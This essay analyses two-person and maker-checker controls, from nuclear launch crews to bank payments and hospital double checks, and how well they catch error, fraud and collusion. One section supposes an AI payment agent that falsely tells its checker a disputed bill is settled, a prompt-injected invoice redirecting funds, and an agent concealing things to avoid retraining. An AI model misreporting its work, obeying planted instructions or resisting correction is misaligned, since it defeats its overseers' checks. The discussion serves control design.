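# Error, fraud and misalignment as threats that two-person approval rules must meet

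## Two-person rules and the failures they were built for

Dual control is any rule that requires two separate parties to take part in a consequential act. Banks apply it to large payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and some cloud-computing providers to opening backup vaults. The rule exists because a person acting alone may make a mistake or be dishonest. AI agents are AI models that act through tools by running commands, changing files or sending payments. They add a third risk, because an agent may pursue aims that its operator never intended.

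The standard example of a two-person rule is the launch crew of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile kept ready in an underground silo. Two officers in a buried control centre are responsible for firing it. They check the code in a launch order against a sealed code from a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn their keys in unison. At the retired South Dakota site described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. A launch also required a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the present Minuteman III, the second vote keeps a single crew from "going rogue". Voting also prevents one control centre from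 blocking an authorised launch, because several others together can override it. In February 2025, crews were still working 24-hour shifts in pairs (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

The rule applies only to the crews. The president alone can order a launch, and no second official has to agree. The two keys help to confirm that an order is genuine, but not that it is sound.

Banks use the same idea for transfers. A clerk enters the amount, the receiving account and the reason into the payment system. The system holds the entry while a second employee checks it against the invoice or the customer's instruction, and sends the money only if that employee approves. In this arrangement, called maker-checker, one party (the maker) proposes an action and another (the checker) approves or rejects it before it takes effect. Either party can be a human or an AI.

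Maker-checker differs from the two-person rule, the form of dual control in which two authorised people must both be present or both act. Launch officers receive the same order from outside and act on it at the same moment. In a payment system, the maker and checker take turns, and the checker starts from what the maker entered. A checker who reads only the maker's summary, without looking up the original invoice as a second source, relies on the maker for the facts as well as the proposal.

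Separation of duties is broader than either. It means dividing a process so that no single party can start, approve, carry out and record the same transaction. An employee who receives customers' cheques, for example, should not also be able to write off customers' debts, because they could pocket a cheque and then cancel the debt that would have exposed the theft. The FDIC's *DSC Risk Management Manual of Examination Policies* (2004), a guide for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, recommends arranging duties so that "no one person dominates any transaction", reasoning that one person's work serves as proof of the accuracy of another's and that fraud becomes much less likely when two or more people take part.

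### Origins in nuclear weapons

That pairing of error and dishonesty is at least as old as the nuclear two-person rule. American nuclear weapons hardly needed such a rule in the late 1940s. Crews stored the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb, which made an unwanted explosion nearly impossible, and preparing a strike took many hours of complicated work. By the late 1950s, designers had sealed the material inside the weapon, and the armed forces kept part of the stockpile ready for use within minutes.

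Fred Iklé studied the consequences at RAND, a research institute that then worked for the Air Force. The memorandum by Iklé (1958), *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, names both dangers in its title. Its proposals included locks on the weapons and sensors that would block a detonation outside authorised use. In a recollection that appears in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), a blog post, Iklé wrote that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to one. The study recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. By Iklé's account, General Curtis LeMay heard of the work and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation. Iklé was recalling his own study decades later and may have overstated its influence, but the dates fit, since *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*,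 an encyclopedia article, also places the arrival of the "two-man rule" in the late 1950s.

A fuller analysis followed in October 1961 from Sandia Corporation, which ran one of the American weapons laboratories. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* sorted hazards into four groups: spontaneous equipment malfunctions; malfunctions caused by fire, shock or other outside conditions; accidental human actions; and deliberate unauthorised human actions. In an accidental action, a technician might connect a cable wrongly, test a faulty weapon with improvised equipment, or brush against a switch. Deliberate actions included enemy sabotage, "psychotic action", the seizure of weapons stationed with allied forces, and the use of a weapon by a crew that had faulty local intelligence or misjudged a nuclear accident nearby. Such a crew acts without permission but may sincerely believe it is doing its duty.

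The report lists the two-man rule, "no single individual allowed access to a weapon", as a safeguard against accidents, along with safety wires and seals on critical switches, strict maintenance rules, and authentication by more than one person. The armed forces were relying on basically the same measures to prevent deliberate acts, but Sandia's engineers doubted that these would work as well against someone who wanted the explosion. A seal on a switch stops a careless person because the resistance makes them pause and look, but someone who wants to throw the switch will break the seal.

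The engineers therefore recommended coded switches inside the weapon, which would prevent arming without a code from elsewhere, and further work on devices that would disable a weapon if anyone tampered with it. They also wanted manuals with less detail. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that got the report declassified, credits this idea to William Stevens, a Sandia official who worried that the training material taught a would-be saboteur too much. According to the report, measures against deliberate acts would generally be effective against accidents too. This is plainly true of coded switches, since nobody would enter the correct code by accident. But it is doubtful that less detailed manuals would prevent accidents, because knowing less about a weapon would hardly make a technician less likely to mishandle it.

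The report also suggested that a coded control might restore the intent of the two-man rule for weapon systems with a crew of one. The second party would then be whoever held the code, perhaps far away. For bombers, the National Security Archive describes a more literal version of the rule. A cockpit switch, separate from the existing arming control, required a second crew member to affirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb.

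Official rules addressed both deliberate misuse and error. A 1960 Department of Defense directive set separate standards for preventing deliberate arming or launch without orders and for preventing inadvertent arming or launch. Air Force policy requires each member of a pair to know the task well enough to detect an "incorrect or unauthorized" procedure by the other. At Minuteman sites, a yellow line on the floor marked the start of a "no-lone zone", and anyone who crossed it needed a companion or observer who could detect "erratic behavior or sabotage attempts", according to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*.

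In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of the paper's eight design principles, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited the observation to Roger Needham and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launch as examples. Once the two keys are physically separated and held by "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", they wrote, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information.

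Those words cover an honest mistake, a person who has been fooled, and a person who betrays a trust. The promise depends on the word "single". It holds if the event that defeats one key leaves the other intact, but not if both keyholders believe the same forged message. Saltzer and Schroeder also insisted that preventing mistakes is not the same as providing security. Many computers of the time had features that caught users' mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that these features might make any breach that did occur more likely to be deliberate, but that it would still be wrong to call the system secure.

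### Error and fraud in auditing

An honest error is a harmful act by a party that was trying to do what it was asked. Fraud and sabotage are harm that a trusted party does on purpose, for gain or to cause damage, and usually conceals. Auditors define the difference between error and fraud especially carefully because their duties depend on it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes the two by intention. The same false figure in a company's accounts is an error if the underlying action was unintentional and fraud if it was intentional. The standard defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". The revised version applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

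An auditor is more likely to miss a serious misstatement that comes from fraud than one that comes from error, because people who commit fraud work to hide it. They forge documents, leave transactions out of the books and lie to the auditor. In dual control, collusion means that the maker and checker cooperate to let through an act the rule was meant to stop. Collusion makes detection harder still, since it can make false evidence look persuasive. The IAASB warns that procedures that are effective for detecting error may not be effective for detecting fraud. Sandia's engineers had reached much the same view of seals and safety wires.

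The auditing standard does not apply line by line to payment approval, because an auditor mostly examines records after the event, while a checker decides before the money moves. In both settings, though, fraud is harder to catch than error. A checker who compares an invoice with a payment entry will catch a mistyped account number, but will miss a fraud if the maker has forged the invoice to match.

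Intention is also hard to observe, so documents may not show whether a wrong figure comes from fraud or error, even though the two are clearly defined. The IAASB acknowledges that auditors have this difficulty where accounts rest on judgement, as with an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

### Misalignment and the hijacked agent

An AI system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its developers or operators intended. Read literally, this definition covers every mistake, but misalignment differs from honest error in what the agent was trying to do. Suppose a company has an AI agent prepare its supplier payments. If the agent misreads a blurred 3 as an 8, it has made an honest error, because it was trying to pay the right bill. But suppose training has left the agent with a strong tendency to clear the queue of unpaid invoices, whatever their merits. It prepares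 payment for a bill that the company is disputing, and tells the checker in a note that the dispute is settled. This is misalignment, because the agent misread nothing and was pursuing the wrong aim.

This is not quite fraud either. The agent takes nothing for itself, and the IAASB's definition covers managers, employees and other parties who seek an advantage. Whether an agent should count as an insider is a separate question. For the checker, though, the case is uncomfortably similar to fraud, because the proposal is in some sense wrong on purpose and its description is false.

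A hijacked agent, by contrast, serves the harmful aim of an outsider. The outsider usually steers it by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. In the payments example, a supplier's invoice might contain text, invisible to a human reader, that directs the agent to send the money to a new account. A rough counterpart in auditing is third-party fraud, the IAASB's term for fraud that people outside an organisation commit against it.

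A checker may see the same bad payment whether an agent was hijacked or misaligned, so the two are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Against hijacking, a company can screen what the agent reads and limit what outsiders can put in front of it. An agent that never meets the hidden text may behave perfectly well. Screening does nothing about an aim that came from training, which may also be present in every instance, or running copy, of the model. A company may have thousands of these. Misalignment and hijacking can also combine, if training has made a model too ready to obey any instruction it comes across.

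### Four questions for comparing threats

A threat model describes who or what may cause harm, and with what aims, abilities and access. Two-person rules were developed for two such threats, the well-meaning person who makes a mistake and the trusted person who cheats. Four questions help compare the AI cases with these two: whether the party intends the harm, whether it conceals the harm, whether the maker and checker are likely to fail together, and whether the prospect of punishment changes the party's behaviour.

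Intent matters to a control because it determines what someone does when the control blocks them. A clerk who has mistyped an account number corrects it after a warning, while a thief who gets the same warning looks for another way to take the money. A designer can test whether a blocked AI agent drops the harmful act or keeps working towards the same result, without settling whether the agent can intend anything. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the intent is the outsider's, and they can try again with a different hidden instruction even if the agent has no harmful goal of its own.

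Intent and concealment often go together, but not always. Sandia's imagined crew, acting on bad intelligence, would use the weapon deliberately and might hide nothing. Honest errors tend to leave contradictions, such as an invoice for one amount and a payment for another, which a checker can find by comparing documents. Concealment removes these contradictions, which matters especially in maker-checker, where the maker supplies much of what the checker reads. An AI agent can write a fluent justification for a bad proposal as easily as for a good one.

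Dependence is the degree to which the checker becomes more likely to fail once the maker has failed. The greater it is, the less protection a second approval adds. Collusion is one source of dependence. Another is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason, and which needs no agreement between the parties. Two tired clerks may misread the same blurred invoice, and two instances of one AI model may share a blind spot or an unintended aim because they had the same training. Saltzer and Schroeder gave related advice in another of their principles, which was to minimise any mechanism that several users all depend on.

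Dual control relies partly on the threat of punishment, which is easy to overlook because it works on people who never attempt anything. The IAASB describes deterrence as persuading individuals not to commit fraud "because of the likelihood of detection and punishment". A second approver makes detection more likely, and the punishment can include prosecution, dismissal and the loss of a career. Minuteman officers carried sidearms and had authority to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorised launch. Such threats can make an honest person more careful, but they cannot stop a mistake that the person does not know about. A hijacker may be anonymous and in another country, and therefore hard to punish. A misaligned agent has no salary or liberty to lose, and its operator cannot assume that the prospect of shutdown or retraining will restrain it as the prospect of prison restrains a bank clerk.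 If the agent's aims gave it a reason to avoid being changed, that prospect could even push it towards concealment.

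## How a second check catches honest mistakes

A second check catches honest mistakes because two people who work separately rarely make the same mistake on the same item. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong details in 1% of payments, and a checker misses 1% of those mistakes. In a million payments, the clerk makes 10,000 mistakes and the checker catches 9,900, so 100 wrong payments go out, or 1 in 10,000.

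By the multiplication rule, the chance that both parties fail equals the chance that the maker errs multiplied by the chance that the checker misses that error. The second figure is easy to get wrong. A company may find that its checker overlooks 1% of wrong entries planted at random among the real ones, but the maker's real mistakes are not random. They cluster on blurred invoices and in the last hour of a shift, when the checker is probably struggling too. If the maker also gets 1% of entries wrong, multiplying 1% by 1% gives the right answer only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to fail on the items the maker got wrong than on the rest.

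People can lose this independence without ever influencing each other. Two clerks in separate rooms might read account numbers from the same scanned invoices. Nine in ten scans are clear, and each clerk misreads 0.1% of those and 9.1% of the blurred rest. Each clerk's overall error rate is still 1%, but both misread the same invoice in about 829 cases per million, compared with 100 if their errors were independent. Nearly all these shared mistakes are on blurred scans. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same bad scan leads both clerks to make a mistake.

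### Putting numbers on dependence

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a standard method for estimating how much dependence between tasks raises the chance of failure, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). THERP estimates how often people will fail at a series of tasks, using five levels of dependence between one task and the next. An analyst can treat a check on someone's work as the next task in the series.

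In the table below, N is the checker's own error rate. Both N and the maker's error rate are 1%.

| Dependence | Checker's failure rate after a maker's error | With N = 0.01 | Wrong payments per million | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 100 | 0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 5.95% | 595 | 5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15.1% | 1,514 | 14.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 5,050 | 50% |
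| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas are weighted averages of N and certain failure. At low dependence, certain failure has a weight of one in twenty. It is as if, in one of every twenty cases where the maker errs, whatever misled the maker is sure to mislead the checker, while in the other nineteen the checker is as reliable as usual. The weight also equals the share of the second check's benefit that is lost. An independent checker catches 9,900 of the 10,000 mistakes, and a checker with low dependence catches 9,405, which is 5% fewer.

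A loss of only 5% raises the number of wrong payments that go out almost sixfold, from 100 to 595. Independent checks miss so few mistakes that even slight dependence accounts for most of those that get through. At high dependence, about 1 payment in 198 is wrong, and at complete dependence the company pays for a checker who catches no mistakes.

Dependence also limits what a company gains by hiring a better checker. If the new checker's error rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, wrong payments fall from 100 per million to 10 when the two parties are independent. At low dependence they fall only from 595 to about 510, because the new checker is still sure to fail in that one case in twenty. Keeping the original checker and halving the weight to 2.5% would help more, cutting wrong payments to about 348 per million.

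The weights rest on judgement. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for them and recommended that others revise them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from student operators' errors on a simplified reactor simulator. They calculated weights from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. These figures are very rough, since each rests on only one or two runs in which a student failed at both actions. Yang and Park list only pairs with at least one such double failure, which probably makes dependence look stronger than it usually is. The same student also performed both actions in each run, so the results may not apply to a maker and a separate checker.

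Choosing a level is a matter of judgement too. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion to the handbook, advise analysts to study the particular work situation because there are no "cut-and-dried rules". They recommend choosing low if the situation seems much closer to independence than to complete dependence, high if dependence seems nearly complete, and moderate if the analyst cannot say either. They also note that the model covers only positive dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely. But a checker may look harder at the entries of a clerk known for careless work, which makes the second failure less likely. The formulas are therefore better for showing how quickly the benefit shrinks than for predicting how many wrong payments a particular bank will send.

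### Where dependence comes from

Shared training is an obvious source of mistakes that a second check misses. If a bank teaches all its staff that a certain box on a form makes no difference, the maker will leave it blank and the checker will approve the form. A confusing screen can have the same result even when the two people trained in different places, because both may misread an ambiguous label in the same way.

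The second check is also less independent when the checker sees the maker's answer first. Researchers who study hospitals call this a primed check. In an independent check, the second person works from the original information without knowing what the first person concluded. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one already expects, a checker who has just read "1,350" on a payment entry will tend to read a smudged digit on the invoice as a 3. Someone who had seen only the invoice might have read an 8, or noticed that the digit was illegible and called the supplier.

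Finally, each party may rely on the other. Sagan (2004) considered this danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. He gave three reasons why extra guards might make the sites less secure. The first is common-mode error, which is another name for common-cause failure. The second is social shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes greater risks.

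Shirking and overcompensation can both affect payments. A clerk who knows that a colleague will check every entry may type faster and reread less, while the colleague assumes that the clerk was careful. A manager who trusts the double check may then give both of them more payments to process in an hour. Suppose the clerk's error rate rises from 1% to 2% as a result, and the checker, now only glancing at entries, misses half the mistakes. One payment in a hundred is then wrong, the same rate as when one careful clerk worked alone. The multiplication rule still holds, but adding the checker has changed the rates being multiplied.

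It is harder to say how often this happens. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not that it is common. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, as Sagan had acknowledged, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. An organisation that adds a second check on payments should therefore measure what it catches before assuming that it has made payments much safer.

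### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank had an expensive failure of this kind in August 2020. It was administering a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, and so paid off loans that were not due for another three years.

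Three people approved the transaction. A maker entered it in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, a checker reviewed it, and a more senior approver gave final consent. In 2021, the trial judge, Jesse Furman, set out what went wrong. The appeals court restated the facts in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) without changing the substance of his findings.

Revlon was rearranging its debts, and the staff could not use Flexcube to pay only the interest as part of this. They had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then divert the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal holding account called a wash account. This meant entering the wash account's number in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The bank's instructions explained this, but the maker filled in only the "principal" field. The maker, the checker and the approver all believed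 that was enough to keep the principal in the bank.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show how much. All three people expected the interest to go out, so the warning matched what they already believed, and the payment went ahead. Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but the appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022.

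The maker entered what they meant to enter, so this was not the "fat finger" mistake that Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), a law firm's account of the case, calls it. The two reviewers would have had a good chance of spotting a slip, such as a wrong digit in the account number, because they knew what the right entry looked like. Instead, they compared the entry with a rule that all three people had misunderstood, and it matched. If three people each failed independently 1% of the time, they would all fail together once in a million transactions. On this transaction, their failures were almost completely dependent, and a fourth person with the same belief would have approved it too.

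If the warning had shown the amount, any of the three could have compared it with the $7.8 million in Revlon's instructions and stopped the payment. They would not have needed to understand the fields, and the comparison would not have depended on what they believed about Flexcube. The bank's reviewers may have caught many other mistakes, and this one failure does not show how often they did.

### Double-checking medicines

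Hospitals offer more systematic evidence, because an observer can watch nurses and compare each dose with the patient's record. In a double check, two nurses verify details such as the drug, the dose and the patient before one of them gives the medicine. Many hospitals require this for high-risk drugs such as opioids and chemotherapy.

The evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors is surprisingly weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how faithfully nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

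In the largest trial in the review, published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues had three wards of an Australian geriatric unit switch between single and double checks, or double-check throughout, over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses. They recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. If one nurse makes mistakes at the single-check rate, about 71% of those mistakes got past the second nurse. That would lie between high and complete dependence on the THERP scale. The comparison is rough, since the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell in every ward during the trial, perhaps because staff knew about the study.

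A later trial of insulin injections, by Modic and colleagues (2016), also seemed to favour double checks at first. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for individual nurses giving multiple injections. They had also counted errors differently in the two groups, using nurses' anonymous reports for double-checked doses and medical records for the rest. Nurses probably report fewer errors than their records contain, so this difference would have made double checks look more effective than they were.

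Douglass and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem by planting the errors themselves. They had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient. Some pairs gave insulin, which required a double check under hospital policy, and the others gave midazolam, a sedative that required only a single check. When the dose was wrong, 9% of the single-check group noticed, compared with 33% of the double-check group. When the drug itself was wrong, the figures were 54% and 100%. Two independent nurses who each had a 9% chance of noticing the wrong dose would catch it about 17% of the time, so the double-check group did better than the multiplication rule predicts. This may be partly luck in a small trial, and nurses may also check insulin more carefully than midazolam whatever the policy. Two-thirds of the double-check group still missed the wrong dose. Koyama and colleagues report that, within that group,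 independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed ones did.

Independent checks are very rare on real wards. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the dose with the patient's record. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 3,296 of these (92.5%) a primed check, in which one nurse shares information that could influence the other. Only 36 (1.0%) received an independent check, and the other 231 received an incomplete check or none.

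Where the policy required a double check, doing one made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It included just 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether they work. It does show that a hospital can achieve very high compliance with a double-checking rule and still hardly ever get the independent checks that the theory calls for. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

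The results were better where nurses had a choice. Policy did not require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses did one anyway for 416 of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. Alternatively, careful nurses may be more likely to ask and would have made fewer mistakes anyway. It is hard to separate these explanations in an observational study.

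Many signed checks are also less thorough than they appear. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues describe, nurses followed most steps of the double check at least 90% of the time but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although a second person can easily redo arithmetic. In the simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff preparing an opioid completed a median of one of seven double-check items. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a study of staged emergencies, recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses checked the faulty step but neither noticed the error.

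Ordinary working conditions explain some of this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a later systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a free colleague among the obstacles, along with a belief that the check is unnecessary. Rank can also matter, since a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one. Koyama and colleagues note that observers saw this happen in the insulin and midazolam simulation.

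Specialists disagree about what hospitals should do. In an editorial on the review, Pfeiffer (2020) agreed that double-checking lacks sound empirical support and stressed how much nursing time and attention it takes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that a shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks that staff choose with care. The two positions are fairly close, because most of the evidence concerns primed or unspecified checks. That evidence counts against requiring two signatures for everything but leaves the value of a truly independent check largely untested. Koyama and colleagues add that a check might still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare catastrophe, a benefit that studies of this size would be unlikely to detect.

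### Independent rechecks and double data entry

Double data entry is a simple way to make a second check independent. Two people type the same records from the original documents, and neither sees the other's work. A program lists every difference between the two versions, and someone settles each one by checking the original document. Nobody has to stay alert for an occasional error while reading through a column of figures.

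This catches even more random slips than the multiplication rule implies. If each typist gets 1% of account numbers wrong, both will be wrong on 100 in a million, but the program will still flag most of these because the typists will usually have made different mistakes. If one in twenty of the double errors matches exactly, only five wrong numbers in a million will get through. However, the typing takes twice as long, and someone must look into roughly 2% of the entries, most of which one of the typists had typed correctly.

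Double data entry can catch copying errors, but it cannot catch a mistake that both people have reason to make. Two typists may both read a blurred 3 as an 8, and if an invoice is wrong, both will copy the error. The method also offers little protection against a shared misunderstanding. At Citibank, a second employee with the same understanding of Flexcube would have filled in the same single field, and the program would have reported a match.

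When a task needs judgement, the checker can still work independently by starting from the original question. A nurse can calculate a child's dose from the prescription and the child's weight, write it down, and only then look at the syringe a colleague has prepared. It also helps to use a different method, such as comparing the dose with the usual range for a child of that age. A misplaced decimal point would then stand out even if both nurses were prone to that mistake.

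A machine can provide a check that uses a different method. Bar-code scanning, for example, compares the label on a drug with the patient's order. Cochran and colleagues (2016) studied errors in 12 rural American hospitals and found that 9 of 10 reached the patient when nurses used double checks, 16 of 23 when they used single checks, and 4 of 12 when they used bar-code scanning. These numbers are far too small to rank the three methods. But a colleague's confidence does not influence a scanner, and scanners fail for different reasons than tired nurses do. A scanner can miss an error because the label is wrong or because staff work around it.

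### An honest maker

All of these calculations assume that the maker wants to get the answer right, and Bell and Swain say so explicitly. Their procedure covers only mistakes in assigned tasks, not sabotage. They assume that everyone at the plant acts in what they believe to be its best interests, and that a worker who deliberately departs from the instructions does so because another way seems safer, cheaper or quicker, or because the instructions seem unnecessary.

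An honest clerk does not choose which mistakes to make, so the checker's average miss rate is the right figure to use, even if the checker is much weaker against some errors than others. Suppose the checker misses 0.5% of ordinary mistakes but half of those involving an unfamiliar kind of tax refund, and such refunds account for 1% of all the clerk's mistakes. The checker still misses only about 1% of the clerk's mistakes overall. For someone who knew about the weakness and wanted a wrong payment to go through, the right figure would be one half.

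An honest maker also welcomes correction. A clerk, for example, hands over the original invoice and points out the digit that was hard to read. The clerk may learn from the mistakes the checker finds and make fewer like them, so the second check can lower the clerk's error rate as well as catch the errors that remain.

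## How a second approver stops a dishonest insider

A dishonest clerk may forge an invoice to match the payment, submit it on a busy afternoon and have an answer ready for any question. The second approver may still notice the fraud, and the clerk cannot predict how closely the approver will look. The rule also protects against fraud in a way that doesn't apply to mistakes. A clerk who doubts the forgery will get past the approver needs an accomplice, and looking for one is risky because any colleague who refuses can report the attempt.

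### Who picks the reviewer

Suppose 1% of a company's staff would take part in a fraud, and a computer picks the reviewer of each payment at random from the whole staff. The maker and the reviewer will both be dishonest for 1% of 1% of payments, or one in 10,000. If makers could act alone, one payment in 100 would have a dishonest maker and no reviewer to stop it.

Now suppose the maker picks the reviewer, and the dishonest employees know each other. Every dishonest maker picks a dishonest reviewer, and the rate goes back to one in 100. The company's records look the same as before, since every payment still has two signatures.

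Most insiders are somewhere in between, because they do not know who would join them and have to sound people out. A maker might approach colleagues one by one until one agrees or reports the approach. If half of those who refuse report it, each approach has a 1% chance of gaining a partner and a 49.5% chance of being reported. About 2% of dishonest makers would then find a partner before being reported. The table compares this with other cases.

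| How the maker gets a reviewer | Share of dishonest makers who get a dishonest reviewer | Dishonest pairs per 10,000 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| A computer assigns one at random | 1% | 1 |
| The maker approaches colleagues blindly, and half of those who refuse report it | 2% | 2 |
| The maker approaches colleagues blindly, and a tenth of those who refuse report it | 9% | 9 |
| The maker approaches only likely partners, half of whom agree, and half of those who refuse report it | 67% | 67 |
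| The maker already knows who is dishonest | 100% | 100 |

The risk of exposure strongly deters an insider from seeking an accomplice among strangers, but only weakly among people the insider knows well. It also depends on whether honest employees report being approached, which they may not do if the insider only hinted vaguely.

Random assignment has weaknesses. The figure of one in 10,000 applies to a single pairing, and a dishonest maker who submits 20 payments a day will draw a dishonest reviewer about once a week. If the system shows the reviewer's name in advance, a maker who knows which colleagues are dishonest can submit honest payments until one of their names comes up, then a fraudulent one. The system should choose the reviewer only after the maker has committed to the payment, and should send a payment that is withdrawn and resubmitted back to the same reviewer. Random assignment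 also doesn't help if the maker can avoid review altogether, for example by splitting a large payment into ones too small to need review.

The calculation also assumes that dishonest people are spread evenly through the company. Suppose the company has 100 departments of 100 people, and its dishonest employees make up one entire department. If the computer picks reviewers from the maker's own department, every dishonest maker gets a dishonest reviewer, even though the choice is random. Two instances of one AI model could be in a similar position if they share an unintended aim.

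An insider with a good forgery may not need a partner. If honest reviewers miss a fifth of forged invoices, then out of 100 dishonest makers, about one will get a dishonest reviewer and about 20 will get past an honest one. This company would gain far more from giving its reviewers better evidence than from improving how it assigns them.

### Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor

The 1% figure rests on the assumption that honesty is a fixed trait. Economists often assume that anyone might take a large enough bribe, and work out what would make refusing worthwhile. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper; journal article 1986) applies this approach to a firm with an owner, a supervisor and an agent who does the work.

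The agent's output depends on effort and on working conditions. The agent knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the owner sees only the output. The owner first offers the agent and the supervisor contracts whose pay can depend on the output and on the supervisor's report. The supervisor then investigates the conditions and sometimes finds proof of what they are. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it. Before the supervisor reports, the two employees can secretly agree that the agent will pay the supervisor to stay silent.

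Suppose the owner wants ten units of output, and each unit of effort costs the agent $100. In bad conditions the job takes ten units of effort, so the agent will not do it for less than $1,000. In good conditions it takes only six, or $600. If the owner has no proof that conditions are good, he has to offer $1,000 every month, and the agent keeps the extra $400 in good months. Proof would let the owner pay $600 in those months.

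The agent would therefore pay up to $400 to keep that proof hidden. To prevent this, the owner must match the largest bribe the agent would offer, so that the supervisor earns at least $400 more by handing over the proof than by claiming to have found nothing.

The owner spends the $400 saved on the agent on a bonus for the supervisor, but can recover some of the money by lowering the supervisor's basic salary. If proof of good conditions turns up one month in five, the bonus is worth an average of $80 a month, and a supervisor who did not mind risk would accept a salary $80 lower. Most people prefer a steady income, so the supervisor may accept a cut of only $50. The owner then gains $50 a month from supervision, compared with $80 if the supervisor could not be bribed. The possibility of collusion therefore costs the owner $30 a month, even though nobody ever pays a bribe.

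The same reasoning applies to payments, although companies usually rely more on punishing a checker who hides fraud than on rewarding one who reports it. Suppose a checker discovers a clerk's false invoice for $50,000, and the clerk offers the whole sum for silence. If the company later found out, the checker would lose a job and reputation worth $300,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss from silence is $30,000, so a checker who cares only about money takes the bribe. To remove this advantage, the company could offer a $20,000 reward for reporting or raise the chance of discovery to one in six.

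Punishing the clerk more severely should discourage some clerks from attempting fraud, but a clerk whom the checker has already caught would then pay more for silence, perhaps far more than the invoice was worth. Rewarding the checker is also risky, because a real checker may be able to fabricate evidence against an honest clerk. Tirole's model assumes this can't happen.

An insider can also bribe the checker before any checking takes place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to let the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. A checker who agrees to approve invoices without opening them never has any proof to hide, and can later claim to have been careless. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

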